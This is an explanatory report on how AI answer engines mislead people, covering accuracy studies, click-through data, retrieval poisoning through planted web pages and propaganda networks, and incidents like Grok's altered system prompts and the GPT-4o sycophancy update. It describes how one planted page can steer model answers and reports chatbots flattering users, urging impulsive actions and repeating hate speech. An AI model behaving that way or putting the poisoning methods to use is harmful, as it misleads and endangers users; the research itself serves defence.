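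The experiment shows what a deliberately slanted summary can do, so it is most relevant to cases where an operator steers its answers or an outsider plants false sources. It didn't measure how often real AI Overviews are slanted. The participants hadn't chosen the question, couldn't click on the results and saw invented web addresses, so they had few of the clues that real searchers use.

The wording of an answer also affects how much it changes people's beliefs. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident ones also shifted beliefs but made fewer people reverse their position. An operator that makes its system sound slightly less certain may therefore make its wrong answers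 more persuasive. A clearly uncertain tone more often led people to go against the AI's position, partly because some had misunderstood that position.

### Few people open the sources

Links to sources can offer some protection, but people rarely follow them. Chapekis and colleagues recorded 91,121 visits to Google search pages. When an AI Overview appeared, people clicked a source it cited in about 1% of visits.

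| What people did next | With an AI Overview | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each AI Overview. They also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced an AI Overview, and Google may have shown something different in March. But these problems are unlikely to explain most of the gap between 1% and the 44% suggested by the Reuters Institute's survey. The two figures cover different products, and people may open a news story more readily than a source for a quick fact. They also measure different things, since someone who "often" clicks through can still ignore most links. People probably also overestimate how often they check, which would account for some of the gap.

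The fall from 15% to 8% is a 47% decrease, but it doesn't prove that AI Overviews make people click less. The overviews tend to appear on questions with one-sentence answers, where people might have clicked less anyway. The differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query, but those adjustments can't account for every difference between queries.

A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026) gives better evidence of cause. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery report that in this experiment AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and led to 33% more searches ending without a click, while users were no more satisfied. A second experiment, by Wang, Gleason and colleagues (2026), also found fewer visits to publishers and no improvement in user experience, according to its title in the references of *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*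 (2026). The causal estimate of 38% is a little lower than the 47% gap in the browsing data, as expected if the type of question explains part of that gap.

Links can make many readers more confident in an answer even if only a few open them. Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which reference links increased trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or made up. The effect was stronger among people with less education and those who didn't work in technology.

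The loss of clicks also affects the websites that answer engines rely on. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimated the effect on English Wikipedia from its traffic records for December 2023 to December 2024, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery put the fall in traffic at about 15%. At least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite carry advertising, so their publishers lose money when readers stop visiting. Aral and colleagues worry that this will leave less original reporting for the engines to summarise.

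### How often the answers are wrong

The New York Times commissioned the best-known test of accuracy from Oumi, an AI startup. The newspaper's article, which the Miami Herald republished as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes 4,326 Google searches drawn from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. Oumi ran the searches in October 2025, when Google used its Gemini 2 model for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

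| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that their links didn't fully support | 37% | 56% |

The answers became more accurate but harder to check. In February, about 40% of answers (0.91 × 0.44) were both correct and fully supported, close to the 39% that Oumi itself reports. An unsupported answer may still be true, but a reader who follows its links may be unable to tell whether it is.

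Answer engines can also give wrong answers when they cite good sources. Google was asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. On a larger scale, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found little relationship between the quality of the cited sources and how faithfully the answer reflected them, so choosing better websites won't fix this type of error.

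The researchers split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of them. About 4% conflicted with the source, and the other 7% weren't in the text the researchers could retrieve. Oumi's figure was 33%, probably in part because it checked each answer against only the passages Google linked to, while the researchers used the whole page. Oumi acknowledges that Google's system may use text it doesn't link to.

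Google said the Oumi study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version of SimpleQA, which Google prefers, are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. That is a reasonable answer to the first objection, but it doesn't address the second, because the corrected version draws on the same questions.

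Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether answers were correct and its own AI model to judge whether the links supported them. People checked only a small sample of the results. In 25 accurate AI Overviews, Oumi's model made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negatives. This is reassuring, but 25 is a small sample for a claim about thousands of answers.

The test may also miss some errors, because Oumi marked an answer correct if it got the requested fact right, even if it added something false. And Google's system may give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart. This makes a single test less informative about any particular question, but it also means that users who ask the same question are less likely to all get a wrong answer.

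### Rebuilding "tens of millions" of errors an hour

According to the New York Times article, a 9% error rate means that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation starts from 5 trillion searches a year:

5,000,000,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 0.09 ≈ 51 million wrong answers an hour

This estimate assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a lower figure of up to 225 billion a year. That is exactly half of 9% of 5 trillion, the result one would get by assuming that half of searches produce an Overview. The table shows how much the result depends on such assumptions. The 2% error rate in the last row is invented.

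| Searches with an AI Overview | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 2% | 1.6 million |

The other big assumption is that ordinary queries are as hard as the benchmark questions. They are probably easier, because OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed in a preliminary test, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Oumi also repeated a search several times if no AI Overview appeared, so it may have included answers to questions that Google's system often declines to answer. An ordinary user who searches once would see fewer of those answers.

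However, SimpleQA questions have short, definite answers. Someone who asks whether to worry about a symptom needs a longer answer that depends on their circumstances, and that answer could mislead them even if every fact in it is correct. The error rate on such questions could be higher than 9%, and errors on them usually have worse consequences than a wrong museum date.

An estimate of about 7 million an hour seems more defensible than 51 million, but it is still rough. It measures only exposure to wrong answers, not whether anyone believed or acted on them.

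### Would the links have been better?

The Decoder also notes that the Oumi test doesn't show whether people would have found better information through ordinary search results. The test therefore gives only the answers' error rate, and their net effect depends on how often those results would have misled people.

Suppose AI Overviews appear on 13.7% of searches, or about 78 million an hour, and 9% of them are wrong. That makes about 7 million wrong answers an hour. If ordinary links would have misled people in 5% of those 78 million searches, AI Overviews add a net 3 million or so errors an hour, but if links would have misled people in 12%, AI Overviews prevent a net total of more than 2 million.

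In some cases the links are clearly more accurate than the AI answer. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview stated that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it. Punwasi noticed the contradiction because he had already seen a news story about it and kept reading down the page.

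The most direct evidence comes from two randomised experiments that Aral and colleagues describe, in which people who used AI search tools finished their tasks in about half the time. They were about as accurate as people using traditional search when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. If that pattern held for every kind of question, AI search would save time but would not improve accuracy, since it would match traditional search on some questions and do worse on the rest.

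The pattern may not hold widely. Someone who gets an answer in half the time may look up things they would otherwise have guessed, and a clear summary may help people who would struggle with a technical page. The experiments also used earlier AI tools, which may have made more mistakes than current ones. Counting clicks or measuring users' satisfaction can't settle the question. A better test would hide AI Overviews from a random half of users, ask everyone afterwards what they concluded, and weight mistakes about medicines more heavily than those about museums.

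## How do false claims enter answer engines and spread from them?

False claims enter answer engines mainly through the web pages an engine retrieves to answer a question, and sometimes through the model's training data. In experiments, a single altered page at the top of the search results changed some answers, especially on subjects with few good sources. Once an engine has repeated a claim, people may publish it elsewhere, and the engine may later retrieve those copies as apparent confirmation. Most of the evidence covers single steps of this loop, so the conclusion that the whole loop is happening is partly an inference.

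### How people come to copy a mistake

Mistakes can spread widely without any AI, even when everyone reasons well. Two economics papers from 1992 explain how. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee imagined 100 people choosing between restaurants A and B. A has a slightly better reputation, but 99 of the people have private evidence that B is better. The one person with evidence for A chooses first. The second person can infer that the first had evidence for A, which cancels out their own evidence for B, so they go by reputation and choose A. The third person is in the same position, as is everyone after them, so all 100 choose A, even though B is probably better.

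Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, called this an informational cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and set aside their own evidence. In their standard case, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and people decide in turn whether to believe it. Each person has private evidence that points the right way, say, 70% of the time. They see what earlier people decided but not why, and toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

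Suppose the claim is false. The first person believes it if their evidence is misleading, which has a 30% chance. The second person then also believes it if their own evidence is misleading (30%), or if their evidence is right but the coin toss goes the wrong way (70% × ½ = 35%). The possible results after two people are:

- Both believe the claim: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195
- Both reject it: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595
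- They disagree, and the third person starts afresh: 0.21

If the first two people believe a claim, the third will too, whatever their own evidence. Two believers in a row are 0.595 ÷ 0.195 ≈ 3.05 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. Contrary evidence multiplies that ratio by 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.43, reducing it to 1.31, which still favours belief. The third person's choice therefore reveals nothing about their evidence, so the fourth person and everyone after them face the same calculation.

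A cascade almost always starts quickly, since the chance that ten people go by without one is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,400. The share of cascades that end up wrong is

0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 25%

If 101 people had shared their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

Cascades are also fragile, because a thousand believers provide no more evidence than the first two. If someone publishes one piece of contrary evidence, no stronger than each person's own, the odds fall from 3.05 to 1.31. The next person with contrary evidence will reject the claim (1.31 × 0.43 ≈ 0.56), and the cascade ends.

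An answer engine can mislead many people even if they never copy each other, because it tends to give them the same wrong answer (correlated error). Its users may also have good reason to set aside what they know. If an engine is right 91% of the time, the odds that its answer is correct are about 10 to 1. Contrary evidence that is right 70% of the time lowers those odds only to about 4 to 1, so a sensible user follows the engine, and nobody else learns about the contrary evidence.

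In the example, this engine would be wrong 9% of the time, compared with 25% for the crowd. But one user who publishes contrary evidence won't necessarily change the engine's answer, which depends on its operator and the pages it retrieves.

### From a forum post to apparent confirmation

The two processes can combine when an engine retrieves pages by people who relied on its earlier answers. Suppose a seller wants people to believe that a herbal extract cures tinnitus:

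1. The seller posts the claim in a forum thread.
2. Someone asks an answer engine about tinnitus, and the engine retrieves the thread.
3. The engine states that the extract may help and links to the thread. Few readers open the link, so most never learn that the claim came from an anonymous post.
4. A health blogger reads the answer and publishes it as fact, perhaps with no link.
5. Someone else asks about tinnitus. The engine retrieves both the thread and the blog, and reports that several sources recommend the extract.

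Copies make a claim look much better supported than it is. If a claim starts at even odds and each page is right 70% of the time, agreement among three independent pages raises the odds that it is true to (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, or about 93%. If two of the pages copied the first, the claim is only 70% likely to be true. Readers often can't tell whether pages are independent, particularly when the copies don't name their source.

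A claim can also get into the model itself, where it may remain after the original page is gone. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, contains Russian propaganda, and that models show signs of having absorbed some of it. Such content can be hard to find afterwards. In a test based on a real case of misinformation about bushfires, *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) found that models lost a false number they had been trained on but kept the accompanying story of arson arrests. An audit that checked only for the number would have missed the story.

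### What one planted page can do

Getting content into AI answers is already a business, known as generative engine optimisation (GEO). Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies in a market worth about $1 billion in 2025. Much of this is ordinary marketing, but in March 2026 China Central Television exposed operators who had planted fake reviews and got an invented brand into the top recommendations of Chinese AI assistants within hours.

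*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) describes that case and measures how easily it could happen with other models. Luo and Chen saved real search results for 225 products, replaced the main brand in some of the pages with an invented one, and gave the pages to 12 models. With the top three pages altered, the models recommended the invented brand in 13% to 74% of cases, averaging 43%. In a smaller test on electronics and appliances, with only the top page altered, six open models did so in 2% to 27% of cases. The same page had little effect when it was lower in the results. Some models added praise that appeared in none of the pages, such as a claim that a screen protector had survived repeated drop tests.

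Luo and Chen altered pages that already ranked well, so their figures don't reflect how hard it is to get a planted page to the top. But at least 52% of the top-ranked pages were on forums, blogs and similar sites where anyone with an account can publish.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, often return to the same few pages. This may limit the protection that consulting more sources provides. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents and simulated adding about 13 words of praise for an invented product or service to one page that users can edit. Between 22% and 37% of all reports then named the invented item, depending on the agent. One edit could therefore affect many people who phrase their questions differently.

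The researchers couldn't test the commercial agents without planting false content on the live web, but they compared what those agents cite. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's agent and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's, so commercial products may differ greatly in how exposed they are to false content. Both studies measured only what the systems wrote, not whether anyone would have bought the product.

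### Why subjects with few good sources are most exposed

Luo and Chen's results varied widely by product type. The table shows how often the models recommended the invented brand when the top three pages were altered.

| Type of product | Invented brand recommended |
|---|---|
| Restaurants | 82% |
| Personal and local services | 61% |
| Supplements | 60% |
| Skincare | 57% |
| Phones and computers | 23% |

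Most models have learned the main phone brands from their training but have learned little about the restaurants in one city. To test this explanation, Luo and Chen asked models for recommendations without search results. The more the models agreed on which brands to name, the less often planted pages misled them (a correlation of −0.65 across 15 categories).

Planted pages also face less competition on these subjects. When Zhang and colleagues asked about supplements for weight loss, the agents rarely returned to the same user-generated pages, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominated the results. They then collected 460 questions about supplements with little good evidence behind them. When they altered one search result for each question, an agent named a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

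Researchers call a subject with few reliable sources a data void. An invented event creates an almost complete one, since reputable outlets seldom report that something didn't happen. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the research group Global Disinformation Index, gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russia falsely claimed to have captured. Asked eight times whether Russia had captured it, the model Mistral Large variously confirmed the capture, attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, added a warning, or found no evidence for it.

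GDI chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream outlets mostly don't. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

Even when a topic has plenty of coverage, an answer engine may not use the most direct source. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) asked three AI systems about political parties' policies. The parties' own websites supplied 60% to 65% of citations for Japanese parties, but only about 25% to 45% for American ones. For the American questions, 31% of Gemini's citations were to sites where anyone can publish. This measures the opportunity to plant false claims rather than actual planting, and the answers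 tended to follow these open sites less closely than official sources.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network had over 190 websites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the sites directly. The main English one has 955 visitors a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the intended audience was probably web crawlers and AI developers' datasets, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that the nonprofit also pointed to faults that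 make the sites hard for people to use.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that leading chatbots repeated a Russian disinformation network's claims in 33% of their answers. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presents the manipulation as established fact, which is typical of the coverage that followed.

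Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objecting that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. In their own test, four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 questions. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claims, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all of the answers citing Pravda sites were to narrow questions about details that only the Pravda network had covered. They concluded that gaps in coverage explained the results better than deliberate manipulation.

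However, that pattern fits both explanations. Planted pages should have the most effect where nothing better competes with them, and someone who invents a story creates a gap in coverage that their own pages fill. A data void explains how a false claim gets into an answer, but not why someone published it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create data voids on purpose, and Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that the two sets of findings don't contradict each other.

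Leaked files from a different operation now provide better evidence of intent. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions. One plan, aimed at Germany, reported 200,000 web pages already created and set a goal to "train" six AI platforms a month. Another proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia with fabricated crimes by a leading politician. The files show that Russian operators want to influence chatbots, but not that they have succeeded. Alyukov and colleagues note that such campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

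Later audits also gave very different results. The think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from an outlet founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the model tested had never been part of the public ChatGPT and had since been retired. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* argues that the study shows only that chatbots sometimes go along with leading questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard on six popular chatbots with web access.

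| Audit | Claims tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated them |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Kremlin-linked claims, most of them obscure | 5% supported them |
| Demos, 2026 | Lurid claims from one sanctioned outlet | 16.6% endorsed them or treated them as legitimate |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | 15 recent claims from Russia, China and Iran | About 25% failed to debunk them clearly |
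| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated them; 20% to 34% presented them as true |

The audits used different models and definitions of failure, so the table doesn't show a trend over time. The percentages also don't estimate how often ordinary users receive propaganda, because the researchers chose questions that were likely to produce it.

### Do the claims come back as confirmation?

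Other websites pass on the Pravda network's content. *Link by link*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, found hundreds of web pages that link to the network. More than 80% of the citations ISD analysed treated it as credible, according to Down (2025) in the *Guardian*. Even a page that refutes a Pravda article may help it by linking to it, because search engines can treat the link as a sign of relevance. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* found more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, mostly the Russian and Ukrainian ones. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that X users cited the network in Community Notes, the corrections they attach to each other's posts.

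In these studies, people copied from the network itself, not from an AI system's answer. Researchers have observed chatbots retrieving and restating false claims posted online, and have separately observed websites republishing those claims. It is an inference that people publish chatbots' false answers often enough for the same systems to retrieve them as new evidence. This is plausible because many people now write with these tools, but how often it happens could range from almost never to commonly.

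A direct test would be hard for outsiders because they would have to plant a false claim on the live web and follow it. Luo and Chen refused to do this, as did Zhang and colleagues, because it could mislead real people. An operator could run the test without planting anything, by checking whether pages its engine cites contain wording from the engine's earlier answers.

### How well defences work

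Ordinary safety filters do little against planted claims. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) gave three open models 247 questions. Each question came with five web pages, one of which contained a false claim in fluent, factual-sounding prose. An answer scored 1 if it asserted the claim and ½ if it hedged or also gave the truth. The average score was 55.7% with no defence, and three widely available filters lowered it by at most 3.2 points.

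Two of the filters look for harmful or rule-breaking content, which doesn't include a false statement about a product or a date. The third checks whether the retrieved pages support the answer, so a false answer can pass if one of those pages makes the same false claim. With one model, the third filter also blocked 98.4% of answers based on unaltered pages.

Zheng and colleagues built their own detector, trained to recognise pages that someone has rewritten to carry a false claim. It cut the score by 26.5 points, to about 29%, and barely affected the quality of the answers. It also worked on pages written by a different AI model from the one used in its training. But a real attacker would try to evade the detector, and nobody in the test did.

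Luo and Chen tried four other defences:

- Telling models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands made them recommend the invented brand more often, by 10.5 points on average. Luo and Chen think that the instruction draws a model's attention to a name it would otherwise have passed over.
- Accepting only brands that the model could have named without searching removed 95% of the invented ones, but also about two-thirds of the real recommendations.
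- Accepting only brands that at least four of the ten pages mentioned caught 90% of the invented ones, at a similar cost. This filter would also get weaker if other sites republished the planted claim.
- Moving professionally edited pages to the top of the results lowered the rate from 50.4% to 42.1% without removing any real recommendations.

Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which almost eliminated them from its search results. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claims hardly changed (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other). This may be because other sites had already repeated the claims, though the sample is small.

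Publishing more reliable information addresses the cause of a data void. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models did poorly on their own, but carefully selected evidence could help. The political scientist Morgan Wack told NPR that having fact-checking articles in a model's training data may also greatly improve its answers. That works only for claims that a fact-checker has noticed, so obscure claims will probably benefit last.

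### The case that the danger is overstated

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed research on what people do online and found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average. Most of that exposure is among a small fringe of people who are strongly motivated to look for such content.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that generative AI wouldn't do much to increase the spread of misinformation. False content was already plentiful before AI made it easier to produce, and it spreads only as far as people want it. Someone who gets their news from a mainstream broadcaster won't necessarily see more false stories even if the number on the web grows tenfold.

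This argument is strong for propaganda sites with a thousand visitors a month. Very few people will ever ask a chatbot about Volnoye, so even a high failure rate on such questions misleads hardly anyone. The argument is weaker for questions many people already have, such as which supplement to take. These people aren't looking for false claims, but the engine may base its answer on whichever pages it finds. Supply did matter in Luo and Chen's experiment, where the models recommended the fake product more often when more of the pages were altered.

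Answer engines can also correct false claims, as chatbots did in the experiments on conspiracy theories. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and Google's AI Overview why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all seven pointed out the error. Across 30 questions, the chatbots were less likely than the first page of search results to leave a false claim completely unchallenged, even though a search engine failed only when every relevant link repeated the claim uncritically.

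The AI summaries that appear automatically above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, but when Microsoft Bing showed a summary, it usually failed to debunk the claim. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results, and Bing no longer shows AI summaries for the questions NPR sent it as examples of failures.

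## What harm have real failures of chatbots and answer engines caused?

The most serious harms blamed on chatbots' answers are deaths, including suicides, a murder and a death from epilepsy. Most of the lawsuits over these deaths are still pending, and the courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot was responsible. Other failures reached far more people, but nobody has measured their effect on the public's beliefs or health, and none led to a catastrophe. These failures show that one change to a model or its instructions can reach every user within hours, and that a company's ordinary tests can miss the problem.

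### Changes to a chatbot's instructions

An operator can change a chatbot's answers by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. This needs no retraining, so the change can reach every user almost at once.

On 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to people on X. For a few hours, Grok kept raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then brought up attacks on white farmers.

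xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The edit had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish its system prompts and monitor Grok around the clock. It had offered a similar explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out.

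Users found the problem because the replies were public and plainly off topic. SpaceDaily reports that when one user asked about it, Grok answered that its creators had instructed it to address the subject. A subtler instruction, like the one in the eight-week experiment on universal basic income, would have been much harder to notice.

Grok failed again less than two months later, this time for longer. xAI said a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought back old instructions that it had meant to retire, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok praised Hitler. It also repeated one neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour, according to *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X, even though the company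 had promised monitoring in May.

According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), xAI had made another change over the preceding holiday weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Both changes may have contributed.

Anyone on X could have seen these posts, but there is no public count of how many people did. The abuse itself harmed the people it targeted, but whether it made anyone else more antisemitic is unknown. Grok isn't strictly read-only on X because it publishes its replies there, which made its failures easier to spot than they would have been in private chats.

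President Trump launched a chatbot on the US government's America.gov website on 29 September 2026. *US govt's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (Oduah, 2026) reports that it soon drew attention for contradicting some of his claims. By the next day, the chatbot had apparently stopped correcting his false claims, a finding that Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) attributes to CNN's Daniel Dale.

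The timing suggests that the administration changed the chatbot, but doesn't show how. There is also no evidence of how many people used it or what they came to believe. People could notice the change only because the earlier version had been public for about a day.

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter people

The best-documented failure is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the update and decided to release it. OpenAI rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

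ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Fewer people must have used the faulty version, since it was fully available for only a few days.

The problem arose in training, where OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

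OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' ratings, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The company also tested for made-up facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. Like access-based tiers, its process paid less attention to harm from ordinary conversations in which nobody was trying to misuse the system.

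A small trial is also a poor way to find rare harms. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000, and 50,000 people try it first. The chance that the trial includes no cases at all is

(1 − 0.00001)^50,000 ≈ 61%

Among 500 million users, the same update would harm about 5,000. A larger trial would find more of these cases, but only if someone looked for them. If the company measured only whether people liked the responses, flattery could raise the score, and adding participants would make the misleading result more precise.

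By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. The first users to get the update therefore had it for about three days before any fix, and about five days before the rollback was complete.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the flattery contradicted the company's own published rules for its models. He found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model with goals so different from the ones the company intended. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

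OpenAI acknowledges in its account that this kind of behaviour can raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky choices, but doesn't identify anyone the update harmed. The A/B test could have provided some evidence, because it let OpenAI compare users with and without the update. But the company looked at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which don't show whether someone quit a job or stopped taking medication because the model encouraged it.

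### Google's health summaries

OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an incident entry dated 2 January, describes misleading advice in Google's AI Overviews for people with cancer or liver disease. Experts warned that the advice could worsen patients' health or increase deaths. No known update caused the errors.

The Guardian found errors in Google's AI health summaries by showing them to specialists. Gregory's *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (2026) reports that one summary gave "bogus information" about liver function tests. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) explains that the AI gave normal ranges without accounting for factors such as age, sex and ethnicity. Someone with an abnormal result could compare it with the wrong range and decide not to see a doctor.

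Google removed the AI Overviews for two searches, one asking what results are normal in liver blood tests and the other asking the same about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that they were gone on the Tuesday after the Guardian reported the removal. The false summaries were gone within two weeks of the incident entry, but it is unclear how long they had been appearing before then.

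The removal was also incomplete, because slightly reworded versions of the same questions could still produce an AI Overview. It therefore protected only people who used the same wording, although correcting a shared error can in principle protect everyone who asks later.

AI Overviews reach billions of people, but far fewer search for liver test results, and Google hasn't published how many saw these answers. The investigation established that the advice was dangerous but didn't establish that it had injured anyone. Any injury would be hard to trace, since a patient who delays seeing a doctor may not remember which search reassured them.

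Later tests suggest that the problems went beyond a few medical questions. In July 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that reviews technology for families, rated AI Overviews and AI Mode an "Unacceptable Risk" for children and teenagers. The products failed every severe-harm limit the organisation tested. Like the Guardian's investigation, the review examined the system's output, not its effects on readers.

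### The failures nobody noticed

Most of these failures were noticed because they were obvious. Grok changed the subject from baseball to South Africa, and ChatGPT praised people so heavily that they complained. A slight bias in answers about pensions, for example, might go unnoticed for years. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how quickly companies catch mistakes in general, because they exclude the mistakes nobody has caught.

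Several cases were also brief, which makes any change in public opinion hard to detect. An ordinary poll with a margin of error of 3 percentage points couldn't detect a shift in one person in a thousand. Researchers would need the companies' records to compare people who saw the answers with similar people who didn't.

### How many users show signs of crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or unusual attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly (2025), so even a tiny share was a large number of people.

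| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

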